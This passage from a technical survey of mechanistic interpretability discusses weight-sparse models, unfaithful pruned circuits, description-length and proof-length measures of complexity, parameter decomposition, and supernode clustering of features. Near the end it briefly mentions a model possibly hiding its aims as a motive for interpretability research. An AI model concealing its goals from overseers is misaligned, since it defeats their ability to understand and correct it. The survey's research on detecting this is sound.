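In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with language models trained on simple English stories and compared the number of nodes in their circuits. On two of three tasks, the sparse models' circuits had fewer nodes than the dense model's. On the third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models had circuits with fewer nodes, and the reduction was smaller. Sparse training therefore seems to reduce the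 number of parts in many cases, but less reliably than the average edge count suggests.

### Small circuits that mislead

Drori then tested whether the small circuits reflect what the model does. In one task, the model reads text such as "when Rita left," and continues with "he" or "she" to match the name. He changed the targets so that the circuit had to produce "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model doesn't behave this way, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the new answers with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. Since pruning can find a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, the circuits it finds for real behaviours may also be wrong.

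That happened on a simplified indirect-object task. The prompts have the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the model should continue with "him", to match the first name. The two people had different genders in all the prompts that Drori used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun on 81% of such prompts, so it must mostly have used the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs produced a circuit with a low enough loss on the original prompts. Many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer when the genders matched. They were small and easy to interpret, but a person who studied one would have learned a rule that the model doesn't follow.

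Similarly, a label that describes a component in the pruned circuit may not describe it in the full model. Drori found a node that responds to the gender of the first name when the circuit is pruned, but not in the full model. In another pruned circuit, a head spreads its attention evenly over the sentence, but in the full model it attends to the name.

Part of the cause may be a step called layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each component reads it. Pruning makes the stream smaller, so normalization amplifies what remains, and a few nodes can have an effect that originally took many. When Drori held the scale at its value in the full model, circuits with the same loss became much larger. Holding the scale fixed improved the results on same-gender prompts in a larger model but made them worse in a smaller one, so amplification isn't the whole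 explanation. Zhang limited the amplification in all his comparisons, because the sparsest models' circuits otherwise looked smaller than they were.

Drori's results may exaggerate the problem with Gao and colleagues' circuits. He set removed nodes to zero, which usually gives smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues set them to average values. He thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for matching a pronoun to a name might have had around 100 nodes. He also attributes the problem to the pruning, not the sparse training. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, in which researchers swap any two values that an explanation treats as equivalent, replace supposedly irrelevant values with ones from other texts, and check whether the behaviour persists.

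A simplified version of a model doesn't always generalize the way the original does. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets and completing code, then simplified their internal representations by reducing the number of dimensions or grouping similar states. The simplified versions matched the originals closely on familiar kinds of input but less well on inputs that required generalization. Sometimes only the original generalized, and sometimes only the simplified version did, so a simplification can hide a model's mistakes as well as its abilities.

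Sparse explanations can also get the order of steps wrong. A sparse substitute for part of a model is trained to use few active features, whether or not the model does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the effect of this in a small Boolean logic model whose correct circuit is known. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same outputs. This supports the suspicion that the short paths in some attribution graphs, such as the one about Copenhagen, come from the transcoder rather than the model.

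A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Méloux and colleagues (2025), whose work Bayat Makou and colleagues summarize, listed all the candidate explanations for some toy models. They found that several different circuits could meet the usual criteria, as could several interpretations and several ways of matching an algorithm to the network. If two small circuits reproduce a behaviour equally well, a person who understands one of them knows one way to produce the behaviour, but the model may also use another.

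Training with sparse weights doesn't remove this ambiguity. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and weight-sparse models to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then tested whether a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero use the same circuit. The models' lists of the ten most important attention heads overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties between scores, but far less when ties were broken at random. Many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule can pick the same heads in both models. Groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than chance.

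Faithfulness therefore supports only a weaker version of the first premise, that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on the prompts tested. Testing it on other kinds of prompts, such as the long lists in the bracket task, can show whether the circuit also contains what the model relies on.

### Hard parts and easy parts

Having few parts makes a circuit understandable only if the parts also meet some condition. In the extreme case, a graph with a single node labelled "the model" is perfectly faithful and as small as a graph can be, but it explains nothing.

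In the Gemma models that Li and Subramani studied, the circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks. A reader can easily remember the list of blocks in such a circuit but learns very little from it if nobody knows what the blocks compute. A single MLP block in GPT-2 small has 4.7 million weights.

Conversely, a very large circuit can be easy to understand. In addition to its sparse weights, each of Gao and colleagues' models has a dense table with a row and a column for every token in its vocabulary of 2,048. The model adds the latest token's row to its scores for the next token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other. The table has 4.2 million entries. If each counted as an edge, the table would have more edges than the whole graph of CodeLlama-13B. But two sentences are enough to explain how it works, and anyone can look up what it contributes to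 a prediction.

The table and the MLP block have similar numbers of weights but combine them differently. Each prediction uses one row of the table, and each entry in that row affects a single candidate token. In the MLP block, each neuron combines hundreds of inputs, and the neurons' outputs then mix with each other, so explaining one weight requires considering many others.

Using finer nodes can replace one part that is hard to understand with many that are easier, but sparse training doesn't make all of them easy. Gao and colleagues report that a concept is often spread over several nodes that also do other things, especially on harder tasks. Some nodes also carry information in how active they are, so a description of only when they are active is incomplete. The averaged signal in the bracket circuit, for example, has different levels outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested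 one.

To test how often nodes could be treated as simple switches, Gao and colleagues forced each node in a circuit to take one of two values and measured how well the circuit still worked. Although the results were very noisy, they generally improved as more of a fixed total number of weights were nonzero, but the circuits also got larger. By this measure, then, the models with the smallest circuits were not the ones whose parts were easiest to describe. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability" and would like a measure closer to human understanding.

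Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights in MLP layers. They removed one weight at a time, then had a language model read the texts where this changed the predictions most and write short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". A rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only elsewhere recovers at most 25%. The rule must also apply to at most half of all positions, so that it can't pass by covering nearly everything.

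In their strictest version, the rule had to hold up reliably on ten fresh samples of text:

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Weight-sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse model trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories have the same architecture, so the difference between them is probably due to sparsity. The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Among the nonzero weights with a large effect on predictions, roughly a quarter passed in the sparse models. Even in those models, most weights have no short description, and the descriptions that exist explain when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

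### The price of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On an H100 chip, the units built for dense multiplication can do roughly 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues say that better software would help, but that even specially designed hardware couldn't eliminate the difference, because moving weights one by one takes extra wiring. They don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

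Within the range tested, making a model larger improved the trade-off between circuit size and prediction quality. When the total number of weights was fixed, reducing the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller but made the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and also made its circuits smaller, with fewer connections per neuron. Longer training improved predictions but generally made circuits larger.

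This trend has not continued far. Gao and colleagues struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and Barez and colleagues still list instability and poor scalability as the method's main limitations. Larger models are also used for harder tasks. Even on optimistic assumptions, Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large at this level of detail, and they acknowledge that some behaviour may have no simple description.

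The researchers tried to get around the drawbacks of sparse models by training one alongside an existing dense model, with learned translations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's channel for quote type and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both changes had effects in the expected direction, but two examples don't show that the dense model computes its answers in the same way as the sparse one.

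Another option is to rewrite the weights of a finished model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a dense weight matrix $W$ as a product of two sparse ones:

$$W\approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and these units can serve as nodes in an ordinary circuit search. Yan and colleagues report that their circuits needed fewer edges than transcoder circuits to preserve the model's predictions equally well, and that fitting the matrices took less than 1% as much data as fitting transcoders. They applied the method to one matrix at a time in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and to all the attention and MLP matrices together in GPT-2 small, where they had to adjust the nonzero values afterwards. Their main comparisons count edges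 and units, which measures the size of the circuits but not how well people can understand the units.

Sparse activity may require a smaller increase in model size than sparse weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on children's stories and let only a fixed number of neurons per MLP layer be active on each token. With 8 active neurons instead of 64, the MLP layers had to be about 2.3 times as wide to predict text equally well. Their main model activates 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer for each token.

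For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept at least 95% of the probability of the model's answer, with a median of 12 neurons. In one example, the model continues "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". The circuit has 11 neurons, including some that respond to hunger and some that promote verbs for eating. Removing all 11 left the answer with a fifth of its original probability, so other parts of the model also contribute to it. The neuron counts exclude attention heads, and each circuit explains one prediction by a very small model.

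Sparsity can also change the mechanism that researchers wanted to study. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports on a version of GPT-2 retrained to attend to fewer tokens. Its attention patterns overlapped with the original's more than chance would predict, but only to a limited degree. The researchers regard this as an expected benefit because they wanted to reorganize the computation into simpler paths. It may well benefit people who plan to use the sparse model, but anyone who wants to explain the original would need to check that each finding carries over.

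### Sparsity as a necessary condition

Defenders of sparsity can accept most of these objections and still argue that people can't understand a model's computation until it has few connections to follow, even if some small circuits are still hard to understand. In GPT-2 small, each neuron has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights. Even with a perfect label for the neuron, a person would still have to account for 1,536 connections, many of them small but not zero. By comparison, the four main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections between them.

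In *The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*, Leo Gao argues that sparse weights are a straightforward way to ensure that few parts interact. Sparse features don't ensure this, because useless interference weights can remain between them. He thinks clean circuits justify having to train a new model, which is not itself the goal.

The experiments give this view some support. Single weights were easier to describe in the sparse story model than in the dense one with the same architecture. Korznikov and colleagues found something similar for neurons. They had a language model describe what activates a neuron and then use the description to predict whether the neuron is active on new text. The predictions were 87% accurate for their sparse model, 67% for a dense model of the same width, and 61% for a dense model that predicts text as well as the sparse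 one. Guessing would be 50% accurate. Sparsity therefore seems to make the parts easier to understand as well as fewer, which addresses the biggest gap in the original argument.

Small circuits have also let researchers make some specific predictions, including the bracket failures. In another case, Sheng and Fu found components in a sparse model that belonged to its circuit for proofs combining several rules but not to its circuits for the individual rules. Removing these components reduced accuracy on the combined proofs but mostly preserved it on the simple ones.

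The lookup table is a problem for the claim that sparsity is necessary, because the table is dense and people can still understand it. A defender of the claim could reply that the table's interactions are sparse, since each score depends on one entry. The claim would then be about how many interactions a person has to consider at once, rather than the total number of nodes, edges or nonzero weights. On this view, a circuit with thousands of edges could be understandable if it consisted of many separate pieces that all worked the same way, while one with 50 edges could be impossible to understand if every part depended on all the others.

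## Measuring complexity beyond node and edge counts

If a circuit is hard to understand because its parts interact, counting the parts doesn't measure that difficulty. Researchers have also tried measuring the number of bits needed to write down an explanation, the length of a proof based on that explanation, and the shape of the circuit's graph.

### Description length

The description length of an explanation is the number of bits needed to state it in full. By the minimum description length principle, the best explanation $H$ of some data $D$ is the one with the smallest total

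$$L(H)+L(D\mid H)$$

where $L(H)$ is the length of the explanation and $L(D\mid H)$ is the number of bits needed to correct what it gets wrong. Without the corrections, an empty explanation would always win.

Take a circuit with 100 of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. To name those edges, one has to pick out one set among all possible sets of 100, which takes

$$\log_2\binom{32{,}491}{100}\approx 974\text{ bits}$$

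or about as much as a text message of 120 characters. Naming 1,000 edges takes about 6,400 bits in GPT-2 small and 13,400 bits in CodeLlama-13B. The list is only about twice as long although the graph has 119 times as many edges, so description length avoids the distortion of edge fractions.

The list of edges is short because it leaves out what the nodes do. A single attention head in GPT-2 small has 196,608 weights. At 16 bits each, they take 3.1 million bits, over 3,000 times as many as the 100 edges take. The edges are therefore a tiny part of the full description unless the nodes can also be described briefly. A sentence such as "copies the name it attends to" takes a few hundred bits, but it doesn't determine the head's exact output. Whether the sentence is a good description depends on how many corrections it needs to reproduce that output, and researchers rarely measure this.

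The same reasoning complicates the results on weight-sparse models. Gao and colleagues note that the number of bits needed to specify which weights are nonzero grows roughly as $L_0\log N$, where $L_0$ is the number of nonzero weights and $N$ the total number. If the total doubles while the number of nonzero weights stays at ten million, specifying their positions takes about ten million more bits. But wider models had smaller circuits, so a model's description can get longer while its circuits shrink.

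A shorter description isn't always easier to understand. The lookup table in those models is easy to explain, but its 4.2 million entries would take about 67 million bits. Description length counts facts that a person can look up the same way as structure they have to understand. Conversely, a training program, its random seed and its dataset can determine a model's weights exactly, and may take fewer bits than the weights if the dataset is small, but they don't explain how the model works.

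### Compressing activations

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use description length to choose between sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary of features once and then, for each token, says which features are active and how strongly. If the dictionary has $D$ features, $L_0$ of them are active and each strength takes $B$ bits, a token costs at most about

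$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

One autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, 65 of them active per token. Identifying the active features and recording each one's strength with 7 bits takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The comparison is slightly unfair because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance. The comparison also leaves out the dictionary, which would take about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number. The saving of almost 4,000 bits per token would offset the dictionary's size after about 39,000 tokens.

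Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider an extreme dictionary with a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. Sparsity alone would favour this dictionary, because none can have fewer active features. They report that it needs 13,993 bits per token, but they seem to have multiplied the 7 bits for the feature's strength by the 1,999 bits for the choice of feature. Their formula adds the two, which gives 2,006 bits. That is still more than 1,405, though much less than the original activations need. A stronger objection is that the dictionary would have more than $10^{600}$ entries.

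Ayonrinde and colleagues found a similar result on images of handwritten digits, where they compared autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The features looked like whole digits from the dataset when very few were active, and like dots and fragments when many were. The shortest description came from between these extremes, with features that resembled pen strokes and could occur in several digits. The shortest description also seemed the most natural, which is encouraging, but this is one simple dataset, and the researchers judged the features by eye.

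Description length also helps researchers decide when to split features. Suppose concepts A and B are each present 10% of the time. An autoencoder can have one feature for each, or three features, for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average, so a sparsity penalty favours it. If A and B are independent, the two features take 0.94 bits per token and the three take 0.95, so splitting is slightly worse. If A and B occur together 9% of the time, the three features take only 0.60 bits, so it is better to give the combination its own feature.

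Ayonrinde and colleagues require independent additivity as well as compression for understanding. Independent additivity means that a person can understand each feature separately and then combine the explanations. Without it, a reader of a 25,000-feature dictionary might have to consider about 312 million pairs of features.

### Compressing weights

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* suggests looking for mechanisms in the weights, since that is where training puts them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) also points out that methods based on activations don't yet provide a standard way to divide a model into reusable mechanisms. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method that does this by writing all of a model's weights $\theta^*$ as a sum of components:

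$$\theta^*=\sum_c P_c$$

They derive three requirements from the minimum description length principle: the components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be simple. They measure simplicity by rank, which is roughly the number of separate directions a matrix reads from and writes to. A matrix with 768 rows and columns has 589,824 entries, but if its rank is 1, two lists of 768 numbers describe it completely.

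Braun and colleagues' method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input, runs the model with only the top few components, and trains those to reproduce the original output. They tested it on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. In one, 40 features share 10 dimensions, and the learned components pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity 0.996) but were about 6% too small. In another, 50 neurons approximate 100 functions, and the method found a component for each function, although some components also computed part of another function.

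The method was hard to use on anything larger because each component takes as much memory as the whole model, and researchers have to guess in advance how many components an input needs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) instead splits each weight matrix into rank-1 pieces. A small network learns to predict how important each piece is on a given input, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by a random number between $g$ and 1. If $g$ is 0, weakening the piece by any amount or removing it should not change the output. A penalty on $g$ pushes as many pieces as possible towards 0. This approach recovered the known mechanisms in all the small networks, including two that were too hard for the earlier method.

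*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, divided the model's 24 weight matrices into rank-1 pieces, 9,972 of which remained in use. On average, 205 of these pieces mattered at each token position.

Identifying those 205 pieces among all 9,972 takes about 1,440 bits. Each piece consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so the 205 pieces contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, while the decomposed matrices contain 28 million weights. The description of what happens at one position is therefore much shorter than the model. But all 9,972 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, so the full list may be no shorter than the original weights.

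Rank-1 pieces could still be spurious. For example, a decomposition could contain a separate piece for every text in the dataset, with weights chosen to give the right output on that text. Each text would need only one piece, but the pieces would form a lookup table unrelated to the model's mechanisms. To rule this out, VPD requires that removing any combination of the supposedly unimportant pieces, not just all of them together, leaves the output the same. During training, it searches for the most damaging combinations. If a decomposition passes, researchers can keep only the pieces that matter for at least one of two texts, and the result should still work on both.

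Bushnaq and colleagues only partly achieved this. A 20-step search for damaging combinations produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model, and a 320-step search produced one of 40. Even without such a search, keeping only the pieces judged important at each position raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. VPD used fewer active parts than transcoders for the same prediction quality when each method was trained with its usual objective. It had no clear advantage when both were trained with the same objective, although it performed better on objectives it had not been trained on.

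To test whether the pieces are useful, Bushnaq and colleagues edited one that is active at the start of emoticons, so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but a conventional add-on trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers describe their demonstration as cherry-picked.

Other researchers are trying to reduce the compute the approach needs or apply it to larger models. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) decomposes only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of texts. In *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai tie each piece to the features it reads or writes. They report that this method recovered mechanisms behind the indirect-object circuit in Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters.

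A short list of weights can describe a complicated computation. VPD's pieces interact in the nonlinear steps of the MLP blocks, and its description length doesn't include the work of explaining those interactions. Bushnaq and colleagues call the description length a proxy and say that nobody has a principled, general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

### Proof length

A mathematical proof is one way to check whether an explanation shortens the work. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest number in a short sequence, and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

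With 64 possible numbers and sequences of four, there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, inputs. A proof can run the model on all of them, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. Someone who knows that the head attends most to the largest number and copies it can write a proof that takes far fewer calculations. This proof groups sequences by their largest number and checks only the worst case in each group, such as the smaller number that competes most strongly for attention. The resulting bound is lower than the true accuracy because most sequences in a group are easier than the worst one.

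An explanation can therefore improve a proof by shortening it or tightening its bound. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, while more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Both length and tightness need to be measured, because proving that a model's accuracy is at least 0% takes no work.

Noise is the main obstacle. To shorten a proof, researchers replace a weight matrix with a simpler one and bound the effect of the difference. Suppose the difference consists of 100 terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1 or less, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. These allowances accumulate at each step until the bound is too weak to be useful. VPD has a related problem, because a search for damaging combinations can exploit random interference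 that would almost never matter in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore don't want complete robustness, but they can't yet say how much is enough.

Measuring complexity by proof length also requires a precise claim to prove. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to state, but nobody has a similarly precise definition of a good answer to an open question. The method has worked only on very small models. Even when a computer can check a proof quickly, the proof may still be too hard for a person to read.

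### Path length, modules and motifs

Two circuits with the same numbers of nodes and edges can be connected in very different ways. One difference is the average length of the paths from the prompt to the answer. A natural definition weights each path by its strength. In the small graph used earlier to illustrate pruning, the output takes 0.1 of its input directly from the token embedding and the other 0.9 through a feature. The average path length is

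$$0.1\cdot 1+0.9\cdot 2=1.9\text{ steps}$$

This equals the total influence of all the nodes in that graph, because a path adds its strength once for every node before the output.

Paths in the Copenhagen graphs of Ameisen and colleagues averaged 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. But a shorter path isn't always simpler, because a big enough lookup table can do anything in one step. To find out whether ten binary inputs contain an odd number of ones, a network could use a table with 1,024 rows, or it could combine the inputs one at a time in nine steps. The nine-step method is much easier to explain because every step uses the same four-row table. So a cross-layer transcoder that shortens paths by merging steps may leave the reader with more to learn about each step.

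Another property is modularity, the extent to which a graph divides into groups with many connections inside them and few between them. For a graph with $m$ edges, ignoring their direction, the usual measure is

$$Q=\sum_c\left[\frac{e_c}{m}-\left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

where $e_c$ is the number of edges inside group $c$ and $d_c$ is the number of edge ends attached to its nodes. The second term is the share of edges that one would expect inside the group by chance. Take a graph with 20 edges and two groups. If nine edges lie inside each group and two run between them, $Q$ is 0.4. If five lie inside each and ten run between them, $Q$ is 0. A reader could study the groups in the first graph almost separately, but not those in the second.

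Uddin and colleagues speed up their search by clustering closely connected features and deciding which clusters to explore. This can miss a necessary feature in a rejected cluster, and it doesn't show that the clusters mean anything to a person. They say it is uncertain whether circuits with more than several hundred nodes are interpretable.

The result also depends on the choice of nodes. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, about 2% of the pieces in use matter at any one position, which suggests that different parts do different jobs. But pieces in the attention layers usually span several heads, so a graph with heads as nodes could look tangled even if the underlying mechanisms were fairly separate.

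Biologists have long looked for motifs, small wiring patterns that occur in a network more often than they would by chance. One common motif is the feedforward loop, in which A affects C both directly and through B. Lindsey and colleagues noticed this pattern in attribution graphs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, the Dallas features promote "Austin" both directly and through features for Texas.

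A raw count of feedforward loops means little, because many can arise by chance. A graph with 55 nodes and a random fifth of all possible forward edges would contain about 210 of them on average. Researchers therefore usually compare the count with those from shuffled graphs in which each node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing edges. For attribution graphs, the shuffled edges must also run forward. Otherwise, the absence of cycles would look like a discovery when it only reflects how transformers work.

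Motifs could shorten an explanation if a large circuit consisted of one pattern repeated many times. But loops with the same wiring can do different things. A loop checks that two signals agree if C needs input from both A and B, but provides a backup route if either input is enough. Researchers still have to intervene on the individual nodes to tell which of these a loop does.

### Whether every behaviour has a short description

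All these measures can show that one explanation is shorter than another, but not that a short one exists. There are so few short descriptions that fewer than one string of bits in 1,024 can be compressed by more than 10 bits. Trained models are far from random, so their behaviour may still be compressible, but researchers can't assume that it is. The question is also hard to settle by experiment, because no algorithm can find the shortest description in every case. When researchers fail to simplify a circuit, the model's behaviour may have no simpler description, or their method may have failed to find it.

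Gao and colleagues suggest that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". They think this would limit the promise of ambitious mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more pessimistic in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare AI models to other complex systems, such as the weather and the human mind, which people don't explain by tracing every small part. They think it may be impossible to reduce a model terabytes in size to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They also argue that years of work on mechanistic interpretability have produced little of practical use. They would rather start from high-level patterns in a model's representations.

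The interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave a different reason for lowering its ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues explained that they had moved away from near-complete reverse-engineering of models. They now prefer problems where they can measure progress, and they try simple methods first. This argument applies even if a short description exists, because finding it may take too long and partial understanding may be enough to solve a particular safety problem.

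Leo Gao replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that understanding mechanisms helps most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model might be hiding its aims. He also expected this understanding to carry over better to future models. He cited the smaller circuits in weight-sparse models as progress.

Bushnaq and colleagues defend full reverse engineering by arguing that a person doesn't have to grasp the whole model at once. They want short explanations of small parts that researchers can combine, first for narrow behaviours such as closing brackets and then for broader ones. This answers the objection about terabytes if the parts are independent enough to combine. VPD tests that independence by searching for damaging combinations. The collapse after 320 steps shows that VPD's parts aren't fully independent, even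 in a model with only 67 million parameters.

They also accept that a useful description may leave things out. Ignoring circuits that are almost inactive is not completely faithful, because they contribute slightly to the output, but it makes the description much shorter and rarely affects its predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest training a decomposition that offers a range of descriptions, from short and rough to long and exact. For a hard task, this range would show how much accuracy each additional bit adds, and so whether a description short enough to read captures most of the behaviour.

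## Grouping features into supernodes

Researchers can shorten the description of an attribution graph by combining features that do similar jobs into a single node, called a supernode. The boxes in published diagrams of these graphs usually represent supernodes, so the number of boxes depends on how someone grouped the features as well as on the model.

### Why features come in near-duplicates

When Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", it continued with "DAG". Three features were active on the word "Digital", and they respond to different spellings and uses of it. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so a reader who studied them separately would learn the same step three times.

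One cause of such near-duplicates is feature splitting. When researchers train a transcoder with a larger dictionary, a broad feature tends to split into several narrower ones. To see how far this goes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during". They found no general "say 'during'" feature that was active on all twelve, only features that were active on some of them, and features became less general as the transcoder grew.

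A broad feature can also fail to activate on cases that a narrower feature covers, which researchers call feature absorption. If a dictionary has separate features for New York and Los Angeles, its feature for US cities may be inactive on those two. A supernode for US cities then has to combine all three features. A smaller dictionary would reduce the problem but would also capture less of the model's computation. Some researchers are trying to train dictionaries in which broad and narrow features can coexist.

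### Grouping by hand

Ameisen and colleagues group features to suit the claim they want to make about a prompt. They may combine features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens, or have similar edges to other nodes. They generally also want the members of a group to promote each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction. If one member raised the logit of "DAG" and another lowered it by the same amount, a single arrow from their box would make both look unimportant.

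Features in the same supernode can have very different meanings in other contexts. In the graph of how the model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, the supernode for Jordan includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. Ameisen and colleagues kept it because its activation on his name was relevant to this prompt.

The arrows between groups also need a rule. A simple average of the edges would make a group look weakly connected if its members mostly activate each other. Ameisen and colleagues therefore give more weight to members that get their input from outside the group. If $A_{ts}$ is the share of feature $t$'s input that comes from feature $s$, and $e_t$ is the share that comes from outside $t$'s own group, the edge from group $S$ to group $T$ is

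$$\frac{\sum_{t\in T} e_t \sum_{s\in S} A_{ts}}{\sum_{t\in T} e_t}$$

Suppose $T$ has two features. The first gets all its input from outside the group, 0.6 of it from $S$. The second gets 0.8 of its input from the first, 0.1 from $S$ and 0.1 from elsewhere outside the group. The simple average of 0.6 and 0.1 is 0.35, but the formula gives $(1\cdot 0.6+0.2\cdot 0.1)/1.2\approx 0.52$, which better reflects the share of the group's outside input that comes from $S$.

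Researchers also usually intervene on whole groups. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "Digital" group, the features for saying D became less active, and so did the features for saying "DA". The effect on the D features was close to guaranteed, because they calculated the edge from "Digital" to that group using the same weights that the intervention acts on. The main test of the graph is therefore whether it correctly predicts the knock-on effects on later groups.

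The size of a group also affects the result of suppressing it. The group for saying D as the first letter has six features, while the group for saying A as the second has only one. Suppressing that one feature had little effect on the answer until the researchers made the intervention five times as strong.

### Sorting by causes and effects

Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, by either their decoder vectors or the graph's edges, but neither method produced all the groups they needed. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) clusters features by what activates them and how they affect the answer. The paper used MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as nodes, but the method doesn't depend on that choice.

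Each neuron in a circuit has an attribution profile with two parts. The first lists how much each token of the prompt contributes to the neuron's activation, and the second lists how much the neuron contributes to the logits of the model's top five answers. People usually label a neuron from the words on which it is most active and the tokens it directly promotes, but this can miss the influence of distant text. In a test on web pages, the eight preceding tokens explained the neurons' activations well only in the first three layers.

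To compare two neurons on a prompt, Arora and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity of their input lists, $a$, and of their output lists, $c$. They set negative values to 0 and take the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

Suppose both neurons respond to "Dallas", so that $a$ is 0.9, but one raises the logit of "Austin" and the other lowers it. If $c$ is then negative, the score is 0, which weighs strongly against grouping them. If $c$ is 0.1, the ordinary average of $a$ and $c$ would be 0.5, but the harmonic mean is only 0.18.

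The method averages this score over all prompts for which both neurons are in the circuit. It then applies spectral clustering, which treats the scores as the strengths of links in a network and divides the network where the links are weak. The researcher has to choose the number of clusters.

On a set of capital-city questions, Arora and colleagues used 64 clusters. Almost no pairs of neurons in the same cluster had opposite effects on every answer, whereas standard k-means clustering of the same profiles produced such pairs 10.3% of the time. This measure doesn't count pairs that had opposite effects on only some answers. The boundaries between clusters were not very clear. The silhouette score, which compares neurons' similarity to their own cluster with their similarity to the nearest other cluster, was 0.19 out of a maximum of 1.

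Language models then write the labels. One model proposes descriptions of a cluster, and another predicts the numbers in the cluster's profile from each description. The description whose predictions correlate best with the true numbers becomes the label. On eight groups that people had made for the Dallas question, the language model's descriptions of inputs scored about as well as a human expert's (0.77 against 0.78), and its descriptions of outputs scored better (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison favours the language model, because it could make 20 attempts and keep the one with the highest score.

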